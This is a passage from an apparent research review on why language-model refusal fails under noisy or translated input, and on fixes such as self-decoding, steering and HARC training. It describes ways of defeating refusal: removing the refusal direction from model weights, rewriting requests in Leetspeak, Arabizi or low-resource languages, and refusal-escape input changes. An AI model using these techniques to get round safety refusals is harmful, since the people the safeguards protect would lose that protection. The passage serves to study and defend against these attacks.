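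Reblitz-Richardson therefore tested causation directly, using 42 pairs of similar requests, such as one for help managing an employer's money honestly and one for help stealing it. Reblitz-Richardson copied internal activity from the model's run on one request into its run on the other, and measured how far this shifted the model's signals for refusal and for moral judgment. The next step was to copy only the part of the activity that lay along the 1, 3, 8 or 16 main moral directions. The table shows the share of the full effect that remained.

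| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral content kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. A single harm direction produced about as much of the refusal effect (0.33) as the whole set. About three-quarters of what drives refusal in these pairs lies outside the moral directions.

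The experiment used only 42 pairs, so the difference between judgment and refusal is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for one overall comparison runs from −0.07 to 0.39. The experiment also measured internal signals rather than replies. In a related test, OLMo refused only about 17% of even the most clearly ill-intentioned requests, so there was little refusal behaviour to explain.

The other three models don't all show the same pattern.

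| Model | What refusal seems to depend on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | A narrow harm signal | Causal, 42 pairs |
| gpt-oss-20b | A narrow harm signal | Correlation only |
| Qwen2.5 7B | More than a single harm signal, extent unclear | Causal, 19 pairs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Broad moral content | Causal, at one chosen layer |

In Llama, copying the moral content produced 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. A single harm direction produced 59% of the refusal effect. Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions hardly changed it. In OLMo, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy only from 75% to 73%.

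A narrow harm signal can't fully explain why noise impairs refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. If refusal depended on one such signal, a model might lose it to noise and still understand most of the input. But Llama 3.1 8B seems to use much more than one narrow signal, and Leetspeak still removed about half of its refusals in Bin Safi's tests.

The models also decide whether to refuse at different points. Llama decides earlier in its layers than OLMo. gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, has not yet decided when its thinking trace begins. Inserting reasoning that described a harmless request as harmful made it refuse in all seven cases tested, and inserting reasoning that described a refused request as harmless reversed 6 of 10 refusals. The vectors at the end of the prompt therefore can't fully determine whether such a model refuses.

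### One direction for many languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found that a direction calculated from English requests also controls refusal in other languages, which suggests that refusal does not depend on particular words. The study tested models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families in 14 languages. Directions from German, Chinese or Thai worked too, and removing any of them nearly eliminated refusal in all the languages that the models normally handled safely. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

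However, harmful and harmless requests were harder to tell apart outside English. The study scored how cleanly their vectors separate at the layer used for the refusal direction, with higher scores meaning cleaner separation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English but only 0.22 to 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. The model can therefore have a working refusal direction in a language but lack a clear signal to activate it.

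Yoruba was the exception among the 14 languages, and Llama failed to refuse 83% of harmful requests in it. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) used Qwen2.5 14B to test whether other languages with little training data are also exceptions. Belarusian behaved much like English. Removing the English refusal direction raised non-refusals in Belarusian from 24% to 99%, and the Belarusian direction also worked in English.

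The model rarely refused in Bashkir or Tajik to begin with, so a high rate of non-refusal after removal proves little. Ivanova corrected for this by calculating how much of the remaining refusal each direction eliminated:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse. In Tajik, $c was already 92%, and removing the direction calculated from Tajik requests didn't change it. Δ was therefore zero, even though the final rate looked like a success. Removing the Bashkir direction also failed on Bashkir requests.

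Adding the English direction still lowered non-refusals from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 88% to 41% in Bashkir. The model can evidently refuse in these languages when something activates the direction, but the requests themselves seldom do. Ivanova counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so some of the original non-refusals may have been off-topic. Adding the direction can also make a model refuse even a question about yoga, so the extra refusals don't show that the model detected harm in the Tajik requests.

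### What probes and direction removal can't prove

These results are consistent with a model representing a request's meaning in one place while refusal depends on a signal elsewhere. The model might identify a noisy request when asked, or represent it as harmful, without enough of that information reaching the refusal direction. *HARC* (2026) treats this separation as a weakness and trains models to link the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely.

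Evidence that a model represents harm usually comes from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of a request from the model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain this information, but the model may not use it. Reblitz-Richardson examined OLMo at 25 stages of training, and a probe detected moral content with 100% accuracy at every stage. The probe was as accurate before post-training had built the refusal direction as it was afterwards, so its accuracy couldn't predict whether the model would refuse.

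A model that cleanly separates harmful requests from harmless ones won't necessarily refuse the harmful ones either. By the measure in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Llama 3.1 8B separated the two better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it failed to refuse 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

A probe can also measure something other than what it is named for. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used a harm direction measured at the end of the request, as Zhao and colleagues had done. In 71 of 75 runs, the last token of the request explained the measurements. For instance, if most harmful examples ended in a full stop and most harmless ones in a question mark, the harm direction might partly measure punctuation. A typo in the last word could then change the measurement without changing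 how the model represents harm.

Removing a direction gives stronger evidence, because it changes what the model does. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from all layers and positions at once, so their result shows that refusal depends on the direction but can't show where the decision happens. The direction might carry a decision that earlier layers have already made.

If removing a direction doesn't stop refusal, the model may still use that direction, since another one in the same cone might produce the refusal instead. Disabling weights has a similar limit. Orgad and colleagues point out that the weights they found are necessary for a behaviour but not sufficient to produce it, because a model with only those weights left stops working.

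If a probe found a strong harm signal on a noisy request that the model didn't refuse, there would be at least two explanations. The model might have represented the harm without using it to decide whether to refuse, or the probe might have measured something else. Strengthening the signal and checking whether the model then refuses could help distinguish these explanations, as long as a random change of the same size didn't have the same effect.

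## What does noise do to the internal refusal signal?

A model can represent a noisy request as harmful and still not refuse it, because the signal may be too weak to trigger refusal. Studies of translated requests suggest that this happens often. There is less evidence for typos, and the evidence on heavy rewritings such as Leetspeak conflicts.

### A score and a cut-off

The argument that answering is the default assumed that a model refuses when a harm score exceeds a fixed cut-off $b$. Scores vary between requests, so suppose that they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, both for harmful requests (mean $\mu_H$) and for harmless ones (mean $\mu_N$). For a group with mean μ, the refusal rate is

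$$P(\text{refusal}) = \Phi(\mu - b)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. How well the score separates the two groups is a different matter. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so a model can have an excellent AUC and a terrible refusal rate. The table shows invented cases.

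| Case | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Cut-off | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 5 | 0 | 3 | 98% | 0.1% | Over 0.99 |
| Noise lowers both means | 2 | −1 | 3 | 16% | Under 0.01% | 0.98 |
| The same noise, lower cut-off | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 93% | 7% | 0.98 |
| Noise removes most of the difference | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.64 |
| The same noise, lower cut-off | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 60% | 40% | 0.64 |

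When noise lowers the mean refusal signal for both harmful and harmless requests, refusal of harmful requests falls from 98% to 16%, although the two groups are still about 98% separable. A cut-off of 0.5 restores most of the lost refusals. When noise removes most of the difference between the groups, no cut-off works well.

Even in the first case, a developer couldn't simply lower the cut-off for all text, because at 0.5 the model would refuse 31% of harmless requests in clean text. The model would need a lower cut-off for noisy text only, or a score that noise affects less.

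Refusal seems to work somewhat like a switch, although no chat model contains an explicit cut-off. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), the internal vectors of Llama 3 8B formed separate regions, called basins, for refusing and complying. Pushing the vector into the refusal basin at only the first token of a reply made the model refuse a harmless request.

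### Translated requests that fall below the cut-off

Aziz and colleagues found much the same pattern in translated requests. They tested three models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests, machine-translated into 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Low-resource languages, such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba, each made up less than 0.1% of it. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests refused.

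| Model | High-resource languages | Medium-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 / 0.9 | 74.4 / 2.5 | 28.8 / 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 / 1.7 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 70.3 / 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 / 0.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 | 32.5 / 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 / 1.1 | 78.9 / 1.7 | 43.9 / 9.8 |

Each request's harm score is the projection of its final vector onto a difference-of-means direction computed from the ten high-resource languages. This direction tracks harm and also affects refusal. Removing it at the most effective layer cut refusal of harmful requests in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

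The score still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, even where the models rarely refused. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages and far above chance in all of them. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. Adding the direction to Qwen's vectors restored many refusals, though this took a larger addition in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

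A lower score therefore explains only part of the failure. If translation did nothing but lower scores, refusals of harmless requests should have become rarer, but they rose from about 1% to 10%. To reproduce the average refusal rates with the bell-curve model, the mean score would have to fall by about 1.3 standard deviations for harmful requests and rise by about 1.0 for harmless ones.

Judging errors may account for much of that apparent rise. When people checked 600 replies in low-resource languages, they found 473 that weren't refusals, and the judge had labelled 32 of these (6.8%) as refusals. A similar error rate on harmless requests would produce more than half of the 9.8%. It wouldn't explain the results in Yoruba, where Qwen appeared to refuse 39.8% of harmless requests and 43.5% of harmful ones.

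The models also failed to refuse some requests after the signal was strengthened. Aziz and colleagues added the direction to requests that a classifier had flagged as harmful. In Qwen and Llama, about a quarter of all the harmful requests in low-resource languages were flagged but still not refused, compared with 0.6% in Gemma. The added amount may have been too small, or refusal in Qwen and Llama may depend on something this direction doesn't capture.

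The paper's title calls these failures "action failures, not representation failures", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and the harmful ones came from safety tests. The two sets differ in subject and style as well as harm, so a score could separate them partly by subject and style. The judge also counted irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so some of the fall in refusal may come from the model misreading requests. The evidence better supports the paper's narrower conclusion that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of these failures.

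### When the signal of harm collapses

*Minionese*, a benchmark by Ifebi and colleagues, allows a stricter test of separation. It pairs each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure and length, so a model can't tell them apart by their general style. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence against a group is paired with one for a letter encouraging peace towards it.

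The benchmark covers 18 languages in four tiers, from English and Chinese down to Yoruba and Guaraní. Every request appears in four forms: a plain translation, a translation passed back and forth between languages, an English request with only the decisive words translated, and a version in another script. The last form is the closest to input noise. For languages such as Korean and Hindi, it is romanized text.

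Ifebi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, and distinguished two failures. In the first, the model represents the harm, but too little of that signal lies along the refusal direction to reach the threshold for refusal. In the second, the representation of harm itself collapses, leaving little to trigger refusal. These failures correspond to the two kinds of noise in the table of invented cases.

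To tell the two failures apart, the researchers trained probes to detect harm from the models' vectors. The probes' AUC was at least 0.85 in the first three tiers of languages, including languages in which the models often failed to refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, from the lowest tier, the AUC approached chance in the late layers. The first failure therefore seems more common in moderately well-covered languages, and the second occurs in some of the least covered.

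Aziz and colleagues had found that harm was readable even in Yoruba, in two of the same models. They looked at only one middle layer and used less closely matched requests, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Ifebi and colleagues also compared the directions that distinguish harm in each language with the English ones. The angle was already 40 to 65 degrees in the best-covered languages and approached 90 degrees in the lowest tier. They take this as evidence that the harm signal points the wrong way to trigger refusal. But unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular, and a probe that performs near chance has probably learned a direction with little meaning, so in the lowest tier the angle adds little evidence beyond the poor probe results.

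For romanized text, they conclude that the representation of harm collapses before it reaches the refusal mechanism. Llama did fail to refuse 99% of harmful requests in romanized Korean and romanized Hindi. But all the published probe results, separation scores and angles come from plain translations, so the collapse of the harm representation under romanization is an inference from the models' replies. Any fluent reply that wasn't a refusal counted as a successful attack, and Bin Safi's results suggest that many such replies could have been off-topic.

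Another result raises doubts about the script conversion or the judging. Qwen failed to refuse 90% of harmful requests in Scottish Gaelic but refused all of them after conversion to Latin letters. Gaelic already uses Latin letters, so the conversion should have changed very little. Ifebi and colleagues attribute such differences to the script, which doesn't explain a difference between two versions in the same script.

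### From translations to typos

The translation studies show that a low harm score can coexist with good separation, but they don't show that typos cause this. A correctly spelled Swahili sentence may be hard for a model because it knows little Swahili, whereas a misspelled English sentence has damaged words in a language the model knows very well.

The closest evidence on typos comes from David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*. They trained a probe to distinguish malicious from harmless messages using Llama 3.1 8B's last-layer vector at the marker that ends the user's message. They then added mistakes typical of fast typing, such as hitting a neighbouring key or using the wrong punctuation, changing an average of 3.3 characters per message.

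With typos added, the probe ranked messages almost as well as before, with the AUC falling from 0.998 to 0.993. But with the cut-off set to flag 1% of harmless messages, the share of malicious messages it caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Scores for malicious messages dropped below the cut-off more often than scores for harmless ones rose above it. This resembles the case where noise lowers the mean scores of both groups, though the effect is much smaller. A new cut-off alone couldn't restore the original performance, because the typos had also made the two groups slightly harder to separate.

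The probe is an external monitor, so a miss doesn't mean the model failed to refuse. Even without typos, the probe also did much worse on datasets it wasn't trained on, where it and four other probe designs had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92. The typos may have disturbed features of particular datasets as well as the model's representation of harm.

David and colleagues also measured how far a typo's effect spreads. Hitting a neighbouring key by mistake rotated the vector at the damaged token by 43 to 56 degrees on average in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. These typos left the number of tokens unchanged, so the rotation came from replacing a token rather than splitting the word into more tokens. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the effect remained.

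A typo's position matters a lot to anything that reads a single vector. In Llama, a typo ten tokens before the end of a message rotated the final vector by only 4.7 degrees, while replacing the final question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4 degrees. For comparison, the vectors of two unrelated messages differed by 34.6 degrees. When the probe instead read the vector after a short fixed text that followed the message, typos lowered its score by only 0.6 percentage points, so most of the information about intent had remained in nearby vectors.

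Noise throughout a message is harder to avoid. With a typo in every second word, a probe that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the probe that read a single position. The model's attention can also draw on the whole message, so the model might recover from one typo near the end but still do poorly when most of the important words are damaged.

Noise in the words that carry the harm may matter more than noise elsewhere. According to David and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found in 2026 that altering characters in harmful keywords lowered probe accuracy from about 95% to 80% in four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. This suggests that noise reduces separation as well as lowering the score, although the two studies used different measures.

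The threshold explanation is most plausible when the model still understands the request. Maddula found that inserting invisible characters into a request left comprehension largely intact, while Leetspeak often caused misreadings. If a model misreads a harmful request as a harmless one, its harm score may be low for that reason, and lowering the cut-off wouldn't help it recognise the original request.

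### Do the remaining refusals use the usual direction?

Bin Safi tested whether models refuse rewritten requests through the same mechanism as ordinary ones. For each model, Bin Safi calculated a refusal direction from requests in the original script, then removed that direction while the model replied to rewritten requests it had previously refused. The table shows how many of those requests each model then complied with.

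| Model and rewriting | Refusals tested | Turned into compliance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Arabizi | 17 | 100% | 82–100% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Arabizi | 29 | 72% | 54–85% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Arabizi | 38 | 45% | 30–60% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Leetspeak | 41 | 29% | 18–44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Leetspeak | 46 | 0% | 0–8% |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect in any of the five cases. The refusals of Arabizi requests therefore depended, at least partly, on the direction calculated from normal Arabic. The other seven models refused too few Arabizi requests for the test.

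Bin Safi concludes that refusal works differently depending on how well a model reads the rewritten script. When a model reads little of it, most requests never trigger the usual refusal mechanism, though that mechanism still produces the few refusals that occur. When a model reads the script well, as these two models seemed to do with Leetspeak, refusal depends on something that the single direction does not capture.

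The evidence for the second regime is weak, because the English direction didn't work well on English either. Removing it turned only 26% of Gemma 2 9B's refusals of clean English requests into compliance, about the same as the 29% for Leetspeak. But when refusals were counted by searching replies for refusal phrases, and a neighbouring layer was used, removing the direction eliminated 93.5% of refusals in English and 25.5% in Leetspeak. The conclusion for Gemma therefore depends on how the test was run.

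In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the English direction eliminated 22% to 30% of refusals in English and 0% to 2% in Leetspeak. This drop is clearer, but the model may not have read the Leetspeak well. Its high score for reading came mostly from refusals, which counted as engagement. When asked to convert Leetspeak requests into normal English, its output was only 54% similar to the originals on average, compared with 97% for Gemma 2 9B. Llama may have refused many of the requests because they looked strange, and a direction calculated from harmful and harmless clean text wouldn't necessarily control such refusals.

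The Arabic direction removed more English refusals than the English direction, 71% versus 26% in Gemma and 51% versus 30% in Llama. The English direction may have been a poor estimate of what controls refusal in these models. Testing the Arabic direction on Leetspeak would help show whether rewriting text in Leetspeak changes the mechanism or the English estimate was poor.

All these tests start with requests the model refused. They can show what sustains the remaining refusals, but not how strong the harm signal was on the much larger number of requests the model didn't refuse.

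### Copied vectors and overlapping features

Bin Safi also tested where the missing information enters, by copying the vector at the final position of the prompt from a model's run on the original request into its run on the rewritten one, one layer at a time. If refusal failed because that vector lacked the specific content of the request, copying it from the original request should restore refusal better than copying it from an unrelated harmful request.

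The results mostly counted against such a bottleneck. Under criteria set in advance, an advantage below 10 percentage points for the matching request would count against it, and one above 25 would confirm it. At the layer where the matching request restored the most refusals, the advantage was below 10 points in 27 of 30 combinations of model and rewriting, and between the two thresholds in the other three. Choosing the layer with the largest advantage instead produced two confirmations, but each involved fewer than eleven requests.

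Triggering refusal with a vector copied from a refused request doesn't show where the failure occurs. By the end of the prompt, such a vector may carry a general tendency to refuse, which would work whatever the original request was about. For example, in *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that skip layers to save computation, copying an internal state from a harmful request into a run on a harmless one added a refusal-like opening, but the model then explained how developers can repair vulnerabilities, as the harmless request had asked.

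Bin Safi also used a sparse autoencoder to compare which features a request activates. This tool breaks a model's internal vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The 100 most active features overlapped by 0.21 to 0.54 between a request in its original script and the same request in another script, and by 0.59 to 0.77 between paraphrases in the same script. Changing the script reduced the overlap more than changing the language did.

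Harmless requests lost as much overlap as harmful ones, so rewriting disturbs the model's representation of text in general, with no sign of a special effect on harmful requests. This fits the argument that noise could damage all processing equally and still remove mainly refusals.

However, low overlap doesn't show that the model lost the meaning. Gemma 2 9B had low overlap on Leetspeak but could convert it back into English almost perfectly. Some of the features that changed may represent how the text looks, and the test doesn't show which of the changed features affect refusal.

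### Can refusal change while perceived harm stays the same?

So far, the threshold model has assumed that only the harm score matters. A more general version adds a term $u(x)$ for everything else that affects refusal, such as the style of the request:

$$\text{refuse when } s(x) + u(x) > b$$

Noise could then prevent a refusal by lowering $u$, even if the model still recognised the harm perfectly. The notice about encoding that made Llama 3.1 8B refuse most harmless requests may have raised $u$.

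In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) developed a mathematical theory of this possibility. They treat a request as a matrix $X$ of the numbers that enter the model's first layer, and study the effect of small changes to $X$. A refusal-escape direction is a change that moves the model from refusing towards answering without altering the model's representation of how harmful the request is.

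To define it, let $Y$ be a direction in the model's final vectors that points from refusal towards answering, and let $J^{*}Y$ be the change to the input that increases this signal fastest. Let $U$ contain all the input changes that affect perceived harm. Removing the part of $J^{*}Y$ that lies in $U$ leaves the refusal-escape direction:

$$R_Y(X) = P_{U^{\perp}}\left(J^{*}Y\right)$$

Suppose two numbers describe a request, and perceived harm depends only on the first. If $J^{*}Y$ is (−3, 1), the model is more inclined to answer when the first number falls or the second rises. Removing the first component leaves (0, 1), so raising the second number by 4 increases the answering signal by 4 without changing perceived harm. If the removal had left (0, 0), small changes to the request could affect refusal only by changing perceived harm.

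The theory makes two main assumptions. The first is that, near a harmful request, only changes in certain directions affect perceived harm, at least when the changes are very small. The second is that the relevant functions are real-analytic, so their values in any small region determine their values throughout the connected region around it. For example, an analytic function that equals $x^2$ between 0 and 1 must equal $x^2$ everywhere on the line.

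This second assumption leads to the paper's trade-off between safety and usefulness. To eliminate every refusal-escape direction near harmful requests, the model's attention and feed-forward layers would have to compute one exact function there, which Chen and colleagues write as $E_h$. They would have to compute another exact function, $E_b$, in a different region to give the intended answers to harmless requests. If $E_h$ and $E_b$ are different analytic functions, no single set of weights can do both, because an analytic function's behaviour in the first region fixes its behaviour in the second.

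This is a valid conditional result, but it doesn't prove that safe models must be less useful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown $E_h$ and $E_b$ differ in every real model, and that a practical defence might not need exact elimination. A model could come very close to meeting both requirements without meeting either exactly, just as a steep S-shaped curve can be almost 0 in one region and almost 1 in another while still being analytic.

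The experiments tested five established attack methods, but not ordinary typos, on five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Refusal-escape directions appeared when the input gained extra token positions. These directions accounted for most of the shift towards answering along a path from each refused request to the version that succeeded as an attack.

Chen and colleagues had no independent measure of perceived harm, which limits what their experiments can show. They assumed that refusal of the original request depended entirely on perceived harm, which made the refusal-escape direction zero at the start by construction. They then applied the same harm directions to the longer input, with empty placeholders in the new positions. Changes at those positions could therefore count as leaving perceived harm unchanged even if they altered how the model understood the request.

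The theory describes a possible cause of refusal failure on noisy input, and the translation studies can't rule it out. But the theory doesn't show that typos act this way. A typo replaces whole tokens, so it isn't a very small change, and the evidence on damaged keywords suggests that noise often alters the representation of harm.

### Does the model rebuild words too late?

Nobody has shown that models rebuild damaged words too late to affect refusal. Existing studies measure the timing of word recovery and the timing of refusal separately, usually in different models.

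Some of the evidence about layers fits the idea. Kaplan and colleagues found that words broken by typos became easier to identify after the fourth layer of Llama 2 7B and were easiest to identify around layers 16 and 17 of 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 32 layers, Aziz and colleagues reduced refusal most by removing their refusal direction at layer 10. If both results held in one model, many damaged words would still be hard to identify at the layer where removing the direction reduced refusal most. But a word can influence later processing before it is easiest to identify, and the most effective layer for removing a direction isn't necessarily the layer that determines whether the model refuses.

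Other results suggest that a word recovered as late as the middle layers could still add to the harm signal. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the average signal for harmful prompts kept growing from layer 8 to layer 32. Busigin and Pinter found that models rebuild split words even sooner, in the early layers, at least when the word has its own token.

Later layers can also change whether a model refuses after harm is readable at an earlier layer. In *SafeDepth*, 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a positive danger signal at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and running a layer that the model had skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one. These seven cases show that refusal can remain undecided after the model has detected the harm, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

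The timing of typo repair also differs between model families. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found many neurons that respond to typos in the early layers of Gemma 2, but in the late layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. All three families also had many in the middle layers. If late repair caused refusal to fail, Gemma 2 should keep more of its refusals under noise than the other two.

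Bin Safi's Leetspeak results don't show a consistent advantage for Gemma. Gemma 2 9B kept far more of its refusals than Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B, but Gemma 2 2B kept far fewer than Llama 3.2 3B. Leetspeak also distorts text much more than an ordinary typo does, so these neurons may play a different role in reading it.

A direct test would use one model and requests in which a typo damages only the word that makes the request harmful. Researchers could replace that word's vector with the one from the clean request, one layer at a time, and check whether refusal returns. If the replacement restored refusal only before a certain layer, and the model normally recovered the word after that layer, then recovering the word too late would be a cause of the failure.

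## Which changes restore refusal, and what do they show about the cause?

Most remedies tested so far change several things at once, and none repairs a single damaged word while leaving everything else alone. Some also make models refuse harmless requests. The remedies still help test explanations of why refusal fails, because each explanation predicts that different changes should restore it.

### Decoding the request first

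Bin Safi tried the most direct remedy, which needs no training. The model first rewrites the noisy request in normal script, then receives that version as a new request and replies to it. Given the Leetspeak potato question, a model would write out "How long should I boil potatoes for salad?" and then answer that.

Bin Safi tested this self-decoding on five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, with 50 harmful requests for each rewriting. Refusal rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and rewriting, stayed the same in one and fell in three. Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate rose the most, from 34% of the ITRANS requests as written to 86% after it decoded them. It refused 100% in Devanagari, so self-decoding closed 79% of the gap.

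The averages over the five models show how much the benefit depended on the rewriting. The last column shows how closely the models' decodings matched the original text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rewriting | Refused as written | Refused after self-decoding | Refused in normal script | Accuracy of decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITRANS | 33% | 67% | 93% | 0.90 |
| Leetspeak | 51% | 59% | 99% | 0.78 |
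| Arabizi | 22% | 24% | 93% | 0.65 |

Across the 15 combinations, the share of the gap closed correlated with decoding accuracy at 0.62. Leaving out the one combination in which refusal fell sharply lowers the correlation only to about 0.58. But most of the relationship comes from differences between the rewritings. All five models decoded ITRANS well, with scores of 0.85 to 0.92, yet they closed anywhere from 39% to 79% of the gap. The least accurate decoder gained the most, so something besides decoding accuracy also affects how much refusal returns.

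Decoding errors rarely led to harmful answers. When a model misread a harmful Arabizi word as an innocent one, it answered the innocent request. After self-decoding, no model gave specific harmful content in more than 2% of its replies to Arabizi requests.

Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell from 74% on the Leetspeak requests as written to 42% after it decoded them. It may have refused many of the originals only because they looked strange. The decoded text looked ordinary and often had the wrong meaning, which would have left the model little reason to refuse.

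For ITRANS at least, this is good evidence that much of the failure happens before the model decides whether to refuse. The models could decode the text when told to, and they usually refused the result. But the experiment can't separate the effects of narrow safety data and tokenization, because the decoded text both resembles the models' safety data and has familiar tokens. Splitting the decoded text into unusual tokens before sending it back would help separate them. If the models still usually refused, broken tokens alone would be an unlikely cause.

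Bin Safi used only harmful requests, so the effect of self-decoding on over-refusal is unknown.

### Lowering the cut-off

The threshold model suggests a lower cut-off for noisy requests. Aziz and colleagues tried something close to this for languages with little training data.

They first trained a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from the model's internal vectors, using ten well-covered languages. They then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier flags a request, the method adds the harmfulness direction to the model's vectors at one layer. Otherwise it removes that direction. The amount added is

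$$\lambda = Q_{0.75}(S_{\text{harmful}}) - Q_{0.25}(S_{\text{harmless}})$$

Here $S$ is the set of harm scores in the well-covered languages; 75% of them fall below $Q_{0.75}$ and 25% below $Q_{0.25}$. If those values were 8 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones, the method would add 6, enough to lift a weak score into the range that normally leads to refusal.

The table gives averages over three models and six languages. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier methods that also steer a model's vectors, and here they used the same examples.

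| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.8% | 34.1 |
| Classifier without target-language examples | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Classifier with 32 examples of each kind | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

Compared with no intervention, the new method raised the difference by 20 points and over-refusal by about 3 points. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed. The method also easily beat both alternatives, but that comparison is less informative because CAST did no better than no intervention and AdaSteer did much worse.

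Llama 3.1 8B gives the clearest evidence for a shifted cut-off. The method reduced its difference from 26.6 to 19.0 without examples from the target language, but raised it to 41.5 with them. Information about harm was available in both cases, but the classifier needed a few target-language examples to use it properly.

The remaining failures differed between models. In Gemma 2 9B, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that still got past refusal, so better calibration might fix most of them. In Qwen2.5 7B, the classifier had flagged 68% of such requests, and the model still didn't refuse them after the method added the harmfulness direction, so a low score can't be the whole problem there.

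The method's success also doesn't prove that the models originally failed to refuse because of a low score. The method adds both a new detector and a push towards refusal, and an outside classifier that triggers a stock refusal might achieve much the same result. Aziz and colleagues didn't test typos either. A language has a fairly stable vocabulary that 32 examples can represent, but noise comes in many kinds and strengths, and each might need its own cut-off.

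### Linking harm to refusal

A model can also register harm without turning it into refusal. *HARC* (July 2026) addresses this with training that makes the harmfulness and refusal directions active together. It measures the first at the end of the request and the second at a template marker just after it. For a harmful request, the training minimises

$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

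where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities between the model's vectors and the two directions, and $m$ is a target value. Suppose the target is 0.5, and a request scores 0.6 for harm but only 0.1 for refusal. The left-hand term is zero and the other is 0.4, so training strengthens refusal. For harmless requests, it penalises any positive similarity to either direction.

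The same terms also apply to the average vector over the first 32 tokens of the reply, with directions calculated from replies. Two more terms train the model to refuse explicitly and keep its replies to harmless requests close to the original model's.

*HARC* tested the method on four kinds of attack. The table shows one average for the three that use persuasion, rewording or fiction, and lists attacks disguised as code separately. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means training on refusals and harmless replies from the same data.

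| Model and training | Three attacks succeed | Code attacks succeed | Harmless refused, XSTest | Harmless refused, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 45.7% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.8% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| HARC | 2.7% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 70.4% | 41.7% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.4% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
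| HARC | 6.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

HARC blocked most of the first three attacks without the over-refusal that ordinary fine-tuning caused. Both methods used the same data, so *HARC* attributes the improvement to the terms that link the two directions. But ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that preserves harmless replies, which could explain much of the difference in over-refusal.

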